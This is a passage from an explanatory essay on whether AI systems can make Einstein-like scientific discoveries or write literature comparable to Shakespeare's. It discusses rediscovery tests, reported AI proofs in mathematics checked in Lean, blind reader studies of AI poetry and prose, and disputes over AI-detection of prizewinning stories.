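His claim about data is partly right. Einstein told a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's drift, and he gave up his 1913 theory partly because it failed to do so. But an unexplained measurement does not show which theory to adopt. In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Newton's law would match Mercury's orbit if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. For a nearly circular orbit, an extra *δ* in the exponent moves the planet's closest point to the Sun by about 180 × *δ* degrees per orbit. For Hall's value, that is about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 over the 415 orbits Mercury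 completes in a century, which matches the unexplained drift.

A program designed only to fit the data with the smallest change would probably have selected Hall's correction over curved spacetime. Astronomers later used the motion of the Moon to rule out Hall's correction. Einstein's reasons for seeking a new theory were mostly conceptual, since Newton's instantaneous gravity contradicted special relativity. Such a contradiction can prompt a search for a new theory even when the data don't, and Zahavy himself thinks an AI could find contradictions of this kind by searching the scientific literature.

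His argument about bodily experience is less convincing. Einstein had never ridden in an accelerating lift in space, and a language model can also reason about one from a description. Einstein assumed that the equivalence principle applied to light and clocks as well as to falling bodies. These were its most important consequences, but the effects on Earth were far too small for anyone to feel. A world model trained on videos of everyday life would show things falling together but not light bending. Einstein said that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, which is evidence about how he made the discovery, but someone else might have made it differently. Zahavy reports no experiment in which a capable model had the right materials and failed to make the jump.

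### What a failure or a pass would show

Nobody has yet run that experiment. *Machina Mirabilis* is tiny by current standards. GPT-3, which Aaronson and Pinker discussed in 2022, had about 50 times as many parameters, and no one expected it to discover a theory of gravity. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as much text as Hla used.

Old text also has problems that more money would not easily fix. Much of it survives only as scans, which computers often misread. Psychologists quoted in Popular Science warn that surviving texts come mostly from elites, although this matters less for physics, since few other people wrote about it. Language is probably a bigger problem, because Einstein read much of his physics in German, and a collection of English books would leave most of that out.

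A failure would be more informative if examiners first checked that the model could do the physics of its own time, for example by giving a model with a cutoff of 1900 some university examination questions from the 1890s. If it could not calculate the path of a comet, its failure to rediscover relativity would not be evidence about whether AI can make great discoveries. Examiners could also train a second model of the same size on modern text. If that model was trained on texts about relativity and still could not use the theory, both models probably failed because they were too small. Levine and colleagues built a modern counterpart of their model for comparisons like this.

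For a pass to be convincing, people outside the project should check the training text for leaks, and the developers should publish every run, including those that produced nonsense. The model should also choose its new theory over alternatives and identify evidence that would disprove it. Examiners could test its judgement by including false leads from the period and checking whether it defends them as confidently as relativity. One such lead was N-rays, a new kind of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903 and other physicists soon showed did not exist.

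Shalyt and colleagues think AI lacks this judgement. They sort physics discoveries into new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. They put general relativity in the last group, and wrote in July 2026 that no AI had yet made a discovery of that kind. Physicists have since disagreed over the value of a preprint on quantum gravity written with heavy use of GPT-6 Astra, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026).

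Shalyt and colleagues argue that the difficulty is judging which ideas are worth developing and testing, since a program can already generate new ideas in huge numbers. Physicists rarely write down how they make this judgement, so training text contains little of it. Training also encourages models to agree with the consensus in a field, whereas Einstein kept working on an unpopular problem for years. On this explanation, the difficulty doesn't come from lacking a body, so developers could address it without building the simulators that Zahavy recommends. If Shalyt and colleagues are right, an AI would also do better with hints like Hla's, which supply some of the judgement in advance.

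To get around the shortage of old text, Shalyt and colleagues propose giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws to discover. For example, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 2.1. A planet's closest point to its star would then move nearly 20 degrees on each orbit, and its path would look like the petals of a flower. The AI couldn't have read the law in a book, and examiners could use as many worlds as they liked. If AI found these hidden laws and rediscovered old theories, but still produced no comparable new theory of the real world, Shalyt and colleagues would take this as a sign that the remaining laws of nature are too complex or too hard to test.

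But changing an exponent is a much smaller step than giving up the idea that time is the same for everyone. An artificial world would be a fair substitute for the relativity test only if its inhabitants' most natural assumptions were wrong. Its designers would have to think of the correct ones first.

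## What AI has discovered that was not known before

A discovery that is new to everyone avoids the main weakness of a rediscovery test, because a model's training text can't contain an answer that nobody has found. AI companies announced hundreds of such discoveries in 2026, nearly all of them in mathematics. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing where it came from. They can also leave much of the checking to Lean, a programming language in which a computer confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. But Lean can't check whether the code states the intended problem, or show how much help the AI had.

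### A geometry problem from 1946

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. Finer grids can give more. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, a point far from the edge has 12 others exactly one unit away, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 5². Other spacings allow more combinations, so the number of pairs per point keeps rising as the grid grows, but ever more slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than these grids.

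OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its unreleased models had proved Erdős wrong. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n*^(1+*δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. With that value, every tenfold increase in the number of points raises the number of pairs per point by about 3 percent. With Erdős's grids, that percentage shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows.

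A grid point can represent a number of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with an endless series of more and more complicated number systems. Let *f* measure how complicated a system is. In a suitable series, the number of points, *n*, grows like *A*^*f*, and the number of pairs per point grows like *B*^*f*, where *A* and *B* are fixed numbers greater than 1. The number of pairs per point therefore grows like *n* raised to the power log *B* ÷ log *A*, and this power does not shrink as *n* grows. It is difficult to make the systems more complicated without spreading their points too thinly, but a theorem from the 1960s guarantees that suitable systems exist.

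OpenAI's staff chose the problem for a test on a collection of Erdős's questions. Unlike AlphaFold, the model was not designed for its subject. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced the proof "in one shot", and that people then used another OpenAI tool to improve the writing. The nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument. They found that number theorists already knew how to build the number systems, and that others had used similar ones to pack spheres and design codes. The new step was to let *f* grow without limit in this problem. The model had made part of the proof harder than necessary.

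Other researchers have since translated the proof into Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of 14,831 lines, and an independent version has about 33,000. Both assume two older theorems, so they depend on human mathematicians having proved those correctly.

According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the solution the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. Thomas Bloom asked whether it had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered "a moderated yes".

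One success is weak evidence of how often such models fail. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of other Erdős problems the model failed to solve in the test.

### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

OpenAI spent far more on its next famous problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real water can't, so the equations would stop describing the fluid at that point. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

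OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite under the Navier–Stokes equations. The proof describes a whirlpool whose core shrinks as it spins faster. An outside force pushes the fluid, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules allow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof yet from an AI, if it held up.

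*OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had its model work on all six unsolved Millennium problems at once. It started with about 100 agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, and later used as many as 10,000. The agents worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. They produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes alone, equivalent to some 2,000 years of continuous speech at the rate Pinker used for GPT-3's training text. OpenAI put the cost at millions of dollars, while Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, cites an estimate of at least $10 million. This is the closest anyone has come to Aaronson's thousands of copies of Einstein working together, though these were copies of an AI model.

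OpenAI began after hearing rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related equations. RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego* reports that they built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those drafts and got no answer.

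OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before the pair released it. At first it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had improved its models. According to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, it later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. That may be right, but it is the company's own finding. So even a problem with no published solution can raise doubts about leakage. The rumour alone was also a useful hint, since it suggested the problem could now be solved.

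The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". But in October, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that OpenAI's Lean code does not match its written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but not in the way the written proof describes. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

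Mathematicians have learned little from the 166-page written proof. In *AI реши задача на 90 години*, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complains that it was not written for humans. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report from December, reports that people are less sure of this proof than of Alpöge's later work on the Riemann hypothesis.

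In October, OpenAI released hundreds more results at once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 of them. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta report of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Torres adds that the Lean expert Kevin Buzzard pointed out in mid-November that many of the results had not yet gone through the strictest checks.

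### How much people contributed

People did more of the work in finding a particle physics formula published in February 2026. Gluons carry the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate how likely different outcomes of a collision are. Physicists had long assumed that one class of gluon amplitudes was zero in the simplest approximation. A group of physicists working with OpenAI found that these amplitudes were not zero when the particles moved in certain directions.

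Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes how the work was divided. The physicists calculated the amplitudes by hand for small numbers of gluons, but the expressions quickly became enormous. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, noticed a pattern and proposed one formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The team then checked the result against known equations. People had chosen the problem and knew where to look, partly from earlier work by the physicist Edward Witten and others. Although Anthropic competes with OpenAI, it credits OpenAI's model with the formula.

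Alpöge divided the work differently when he worked on the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes below any given value stays as close as possible to a known estimate. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the hypothesis.

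Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Claude supplied key steps and that Alpöge warned that his own summary of them might make no sense. According to Port, the collaboration lasted about six weeks. Alpöge could not have written the proof alone, and a model working alone from one prompt might not have found it.

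The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the certificate that two Lean organisations endorsed the next day, which says that both the statement and the proof are correct. The organisations ran several independently written checkers, in case one had a bug. Torres reports that they also confirmed that the theorem matched an existing statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library. The proof is therefore very unlikely to be wrong, although nobody can yet explain it.

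On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

The Clay Institute has not decided whether Alpöge should have the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The number theorist Frank Calegari compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book, without claiming to have written it, though finding the right book in such a library is as hard as writing it.

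Outside mathematics, it is often harder to separate an AI's contribution from what people told it. If biologists share years of unpublished findings with a model and it then proposes how a new enzyme works, the model may have added something, but it did not start from published knowledge alone. Only a record of what the biologists told it would show how much it added.

### Answers and new concepts

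People had already posed the questions behind the gluon formula and the proofs about unit distances, fluids and primes. Deutsch would want a thinker to choose its own problems, and none of these cases shows an AI doing so. In a 2026 test called First Proof, mathematicians gave AI systems ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. OpenAI claimed to have solved six, though at least one of its prompts named the kind of argument to try. The mathematicians also pointed out that most research consists of working out what the question is.

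Einstein's question was not entirely new either, but his answer changed the concepts in it. Before 1905, physicists could ask whether two distant events happened at the same time and expect one correct answer. In special relativity, the answer depends on how the observer is moving. OpenAI's geometry result changed what mathematicians believed about points and distances, but it did not change the meaning of "point" or "distance".

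A proof can need new concepts even when its question is old, which makes that contrast less sharp than it looks. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said people valued problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. According to Understanding AI, nobody can yet say whether Alpöge's proof contains such ideas. On a first look, Tao thought it drew on a lot of existing number theory. Alpöge expects a simpler proof to make most of his argument unnecessary.

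Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiments, places the Erdős result somewhere between routine problem-solving and Einstein's work. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), he considers it a real conceptual advance in which the model introduced some small new abstractions rather than only searching by brute force. He adds that the model was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, whereas Einstein's breakthrough came from somewhere that seemed unconnected.

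Some writers consider this a difference in kind. Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, agrees with Zahavy that language models can't make Einstein's intuitive jump, and puts more weight on conviction. Einstein could not accept that gravity and electromagnetism followed separate rules. Michael Faraday's Christian faith led him to expect that apparently separate forces were connected. Leslie thinks scientists used such beliefs to decide where to look when the data gave no guidance, and that only humans have such beliefs for now.

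Conviction is an unreliable guide, however. Einstein's belief in a unified nature also kept him working for decades on an unsuccessful theory. Developers could perhaps give many copies of a model different convictions and see which produced good results, though someone would still have to recognise those results. Leslie's view also creates a problem for defining intelligence by feats. He doubts that Einstein was obviously more intelligent than Max Planck or Niels Bohr, and if relativity came more from conviction than from intelligence, it is an odd achievement to define intelligence by.

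The argument that AI's discoveries differ from Einstein's only in degree starts with how much Einstein borrowed. For general relativity, he took the geometry of curved spaces, which Riemann had helped to create, and applied it to gravity. OpenAI's model similarly took number systems from one field and applied them to a question in another. The number theorist Arul Shankar, who helped check the model's proof, thinks it shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. Einstein's step was much larger, since he also had to see that gravity was a matter of geometry. But if small abstractions count as conceptual advances, as Mullainathan thinks, there is no obvious point at which larger ones become impossible for a machine.

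Another Millennium problem may help to distinguish the two views. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Solving the problem requires a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it has a "mass gap", which rules out particles with no mass. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists whom OpenAI had asked to assess the proof said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. They did not release the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand".

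The proof extends methods that the physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten, who helped write the official problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If so, the AI mainly supplied skilled labour that physics had lacked. Witten sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap, so an AI proof of it would be better evidence that a machine can supply the concepts too. He guesses that such a proof is "pretty far off". But such guesses have a poor record, since Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

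## How AI poetry and fiction compare with the work of great writers

Physicists could mark an AI's attempt at general relativity by checking whether its equations were equivalent to Einstein's, but an AI's attempt at a great play can't be marked by checking whether it matches *Hamlet*. A model trained only on texts from before 1590 could know the story, which a French writer had published in 1570, and it might write a fine tragedy about a prince avenging his father. But nothing in those texts would lead it to Shakespeare's words. If it produced *Hamlet* word for word, the examiners would have to suspect that the play had leaked into its training data.

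The examiners would have to judge the new tragedy on its merits, and they could ask another AI to help. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of research on AI and stories, explains that AI judges are attractive because they don't need a reference answer for comparison. But these judges tend to prefer AI writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people who didn't know who had written a set of stories rated the human and AI ones about equally on most of 11 measures of creativity. The AI stories scored higher on two, authenticity and elaboration. A language model that also wasn't told who had written the stories strongly preferred the AI ones. *StoryAlign* (2026) found a similar bias in programs that developers use to score stories during training, so a model trained on their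 scores may learn to write even more like an AI.

### Shakespeare against ChatGPT

A widely reported experiment with poetry showed that human readers have their own biases. Porter and Machery (2024) chose ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Whitman and Dickinson, and took five of the less famous poems by each. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five it wrote, regardless of quality. Then 1,634 people each read five poems by one poet and five imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Real poets had written all five of the poems that readers were least likely to think human.

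Another 696 people rated ten of the poems for 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who knew nothing about the authors preferred the AI poems.

Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, found the AI poems easy to tell from the human ones. His rule is that ChatGPT wrote any poem that is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas rhyming in pairs or alternately. The rule is right about 88 percent of the time, although it wrongly attributes all five Shakespeare sonnets in the sample to ChatGPT. Davis found hardly an original thought or phrase in the 50 AI poems. In one imitation of the Beat poet Allen Ginsberg, art is a beacon of hope "That helps us to cope and to cope."

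ChatGPT had also copied some of the better lines in its poems. One imitation of Chaucer was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and one of Dickinson began with a whole stanza of hers, so readers who guessed that a person had written these poems were largely right.

Porter and Machery think readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human ones for a machine's incoherence. About 90 percent of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, but those with more experience were not measurably better at telling the two kinds apart.

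Some knowledge of poetry didn't help readers tell AI poems from human ones in *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026). Sixteen people who knew English poetry and AI writing made 320 guesses and got 44.7 percent right. Three quarters of the poems were by AI, so answering "AI" every time would have scored 75 percent. The paper's conclusion that AI has reached "absolute stylistic balance" with human poets goes too far, because readers can fail to tell two texts apart even when one is better. Someone who reads no Chinese, for example, could not tell a great Chinese poem from a bad one.

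Readers judged poems badly long before AI could write them. Davis describes an experiment by the critic I. A. Richards, published in 1929, in which students commented on 13 poems without knowing who had written them. One said that a sonnet by John Donne aroused only disgust, and another called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst they had ever read. Several praised a piece by Alfred Noyes that George Orwell later dismissed as bombast. If students who didn't know the poets could prefer Noyes to Donne, then readers preferring ChatGPT's poems to Shakespeare's is weak evidence that ChatGPT's are better.

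### Experts, general readers and retrained models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used a harder test and more expert judges. They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, some of whom have since signed contracts with major publishers. The writers imitated 50 prizewinning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, they were given 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

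The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. They made 30 versions, each trained on the complete works of one living author. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages in pairs, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage:

| | Models given instructions only | Fine-tuned models |
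|---|---|---|
| Better writing, according to expert writers | 26% | 58% |
| Better writing, according to general readers | 57% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, according to expert writers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style, according to general readers | 51% | 80% |

The paper gives most of its results as odds ratios, which readers can convert to the percentages in the middle column. These ratios can make a preference look larger than it is. When experts judged style, the odds of winning were 74 to 26 (about 2.8) for a fine-tuned model and 26 to 74 (about 0.35) for its human rival. Dividing the first by the second gives the published ratio of roughly 8, although experts still chose the human passage about a quarter of the time.

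Fine-tuning made a big difference, probably in part because it removed clichés that the experts disliked. It was also cheap, at a median cost of $81 per author. But each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, so the result depends on 30 short pieces of prose. The experts' preference on quality was modest, with a margin of error from about 52 to 63 percent.

The fine-tuned models also beat other imitators, not the authors themselves. A model can match Han Kang's style better than a graduate student does without writing as well as Han Kang. The summaries already specified what would happen in each passage, and 450 words is about 1.5 percent of the length of *Hamlet*. Chakrabarty and colleagues say models at the time could not sustain a long narrative without human help, though they expected this to change.

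General readers liked AI prose even when the models had not been fine-tuned. In a *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 people compared human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI ones. General readers in the follow-up study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), mostly said they chose a passage because it flowed well or was easier to follow. They hardly agreed with one another about the quality of passages from models without fine-tuning. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the experts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

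The follow-up also interviewed 21 of the expert writers after telling them they had preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

Readers can also prefer a story that they think is worse. For *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), GPT-4o wrote new stories from the premises of ten stories that had won a flash fiction competition. Readers who didn't know the source found the AI stories more kitschy, even when they liked them better. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the finding fits Davis's view that people may reasonably prefer a cheerful, shallow poem to a better one. Readers' preferences are therefore a poor test of whether a machine has equalled Shakespeare.

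### Belief about the author

Blind tests are necessary because readers judge a text partly by who they think wrote it. In Porter and Machery's second experiment, people who were told that a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 of the 14 qualities, whoever had really written it. But the other label named a well-known poet, and *Beauty Is Human* (2026) points out that this combines two claims, that the author is human and that the author is famous. Readers may have given higher ratings out of deference to a famous name such as Shakespeare's.

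*Beauty Is Human* argues that when people love a piece of AI art, they think a human made it. It reanalyses the answers of the 230 people in Porter and Machery's study who were told nothing about who wrote the poems. They rated each poem before guessing its source, so giving the guess could not change the rating. However, the consent form had told them that the study was about authorship, so they may have been guessing silently as they read.

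The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize showed how strongly the suspicion of AI authorship affects readers. The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026) reports that readers and a panel of five judges narrowed 7,806 entries to five regional winners. Associated Press' *AI controversy swirls around writer from Trinidad and Tobago* (2026) reports that one judge called the language of the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, "sublime". After the story was published in May, the detection program Pangram rated it as entirely AI-generated, and people online began to criticize phrases such as "air clung thick as porridge skin".

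Nazir denied using AI and said he dictates his work into his phone. The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026) reports that the Commonwealth Foundation interviewed all five winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. The foundation concluded that none had used AI to write their stories, and gave Nazir the overall prize.

In October, Pangram also flagged "The Blue Fighter", for which the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza had just won the Caine Prize. He told Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, that the story came from his family's experiences. allAfrica's *Author Simbarashe Kundizeza Cleared of AI Allegations* reports that the organisers found no evidence of AI use after interviewing him and having experts analyse data from his drafts.

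In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026) calls AI detectors unreliable and biased against people who write "non-standard" English. Pangram never mistook human writing for AI writing in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, but all the human writers lived in the United States and came from its top writing programmes, so the result is weak evidence of how often Pangram is wrong about writers from Trinidad or Zimbabwe. It also missed 97 percent of the fine-tuned AI passages. Neither prize is evidence that AI can win a major literary award, since both reviews found that people had written the stories.

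Competitions that allow AI are more informative. Yu reports in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that organisers of Japan's Hoshi award for short stories counted 2,107 entries in 2026, of which 491 were partly created by AI. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, but its contribution varied greatly. The grand prize winner apparently used it only to name a fictional disease, while another winner extensively rewrote material from ChatGPT and gave the story a new ending.

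AI wrote most of the text of a book that won Slovakia's prize for the best original poetry collection in 2021. Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák trained GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-3, on 2,108 Slovak works, then chose and lightly edited the poems. Much of the achievement may lie in their choices, because even a weak model will occasionally write a good poem if it writes thousands. In a haiku experiment described in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), AI haiku produced with human intervention got higher ratings for beauty than both human haiku and unaided AI haiku.

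### Imitating a style and making a new one

Most of these comparisons ask a machine to imitate an existing style, whereas Shakespeare had to develop his own. In his 2024 talk, Aaronson illustrates this difference by imagining an AI that writes 5,000 more songs like the Beatles' "Yesterday" and "Hey Jude". He thinks most people would say that it had matched only the band's technique, and would ask whether it would have written "A Day in the Life" when nobody had written anything like it.

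Nick Drozd, one of Aaronson's readers, asked how many human artists ever find a new voice. Very few do, but the feat definition takes its standard from Shakespeare, who did. The work must also be good, because newness alone is easy to achieve. A program that chose improbable words would soon write something unlike any existing poem, but hardly anyone would want to read it.

*Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes how human experts gave a language model feedback to try to develop a new voice for an invented poet, Naomi Efron. In a blind test, 50 students and humanities graduates tried to distinguish Efron's poems from those of established poets. Such a test can show whether the poems pass as human, but not whether the voice is new. The experts would deserve some of the credit for any new voice, because their feedback guided the model.

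AI writing tends to be repetitive, which makes a distinctive voice less likely. All five of ChatGPT's imitations of T. S. Eliot contained the word "city" or "cityscape". Whitman mostly wrote without rhyme or regular metre, but ChatGPT's imitations of him rhymed. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites a comparison of 5,760 GPT poems with 3,874 human ones, in which the GPT poems repeatedly used rhyme, four-line stanzas and the word "we". It also cites a finding that larger models sometimes produce less varied writing than smaller ones, so the repetition may not disappear as models grow.

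Prose shows a similar pattern. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measured how hard each next word was to predict and found that AI prose stayed within a narrower, more predictable range than professional writers' prose. But this measure is a poor guide to quality. For stories from the *New Yorker*, the correlation between the two was 0.02 for human writing and 0.05 for AI writing, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

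Most blind tests miss how similar a model's pieces are to one another, because a reader who sees only one piece cannot compare it with the rest. Chakrabarty and colleagues' test has this limitation, since it used one passage from each fine-tuned model. Shakespeare's reputation depends partly on his range, which includes *Hamlet*, *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and the sonnets.

### Greatness in the text and greatness through influence

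Aaronson argues that people remember the Beatles for their songs, but also because the band aimed at something no musician had quite aimed at before and changed public taste so that listeners came to want it too. On this view, a work's greatness depends partly on how it affects later audiences and artists. A machine could match Shakespeare's language and still not be great in this sense, because it would not have changed what people want from a play.

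Shakespeare's reputation was less secure at first. The diarist Samuel Pepys saw *A Midsummer Night's Dream* in 1662 and called it the "most insipid ridiculous play that ever I saw in my life". From 1681, theatres replaced *King Lear* with a version by Nahum Tate in which Lear survives, and they kept the happy ending for about 150 years.

In an experiment published in 2006, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and two colleagues showed that popularity can depend on chance. More than 14,000 people listened to 48 songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. The researchers divided most of them into eight groups, where people could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another. But the songs liked best by people who could not see others' choices rarely did badly in these groups, and those they liked least rarely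 did well.

Davis thinks the quality of a work lies mainly in the text. He considers it close to an objective truth that a real Whitman poem is better than ChatGPT's imitation. He also thinks psychologists and linguists could show this by defining measurable criteria, such as richness and sophistication. He has not produced such a test, and experts would argue about the criteria. His claim is convincing for a gap as large as the one between Whitman and ChatGPT-3.5, but when two plays are both good, chance and fashion could easily decide which one becomes famous.

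Influence is a poor criterion for defining intelligence, because it can come long after the work. Emily Dickinson wrote nearly 1,800 poems, but only about ten appeared in print before she died in 1886. If greatness required influence, she would have become a great poet after her death, without having written anything more or become more intelligent. A machine that wrote a masterpiece this year would likewise have had no time to influence anybody.

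### The argument from endless copies

Aaronson also gives a reason why machines might never acquire that kind of influence. He never wanted to frame an AI's poem or picture, no matter how good it was, because he could get a thousand others just as good by refreshing the page. A person who publishes a book commits to it, he argues, but the output of a model involves no such commitment because the user can always ask for something different. He sees no reason for people to follow a machine in one artistic direction when they can see a thousand others it might have taken. He thinks that if a person selects one of the works and promotes it, that person has made the decisive choice.

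Aaronson concedes that this is "completely unfair" to AI, since a machine could have the influence of a genius if people agreed not to look at its other 10,000 attempts, but he thinks people will feel this way regardless. He connects this feeling with the possibility that quantum physics prevents anyone from perfectly copying a human being. In a comment on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Vanessa Kosoy calls that connection odd. It is hard to see why readers of *Hamlet* should care whether anyone could have copied its author.

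The argument concerns how much people would value a machine's works, not the machine's ability. A program that could write a thousand plays as good as *Hamlet* would be a better playwright than Shakespeare. Aaronson's 2022 argument depended on this reasoning, because he offered a thousand excellent novels by a simulated Austen as a sign of superintelligence.

Scarcity is not a quality of the text either. Suppose developers ran a model once, kept the single play it wrote and deleted the model. Nobody could generate another, so the play would be as scarce as a human one, but its words would be the same as if the model still existed. Shakespeare also left no single definite *Hamlet*. The play survives in three early versions, and the famous speech in the one printed in 1603 begins "To be, or not to be, ay, there's the point". Modern editors choose between the versions line by line, but nobody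 credits them with the play.

A reader called JimV guessed that he would dislike about 95 of any 100 books picked at random from a library, so he would welcome more to choose from. Aaronson is still right that an abundance of works would change how people share literature. Watching a thousand plays at one a day would take nearly three years, and two friends who each picked their own would rarely have seen the same one.
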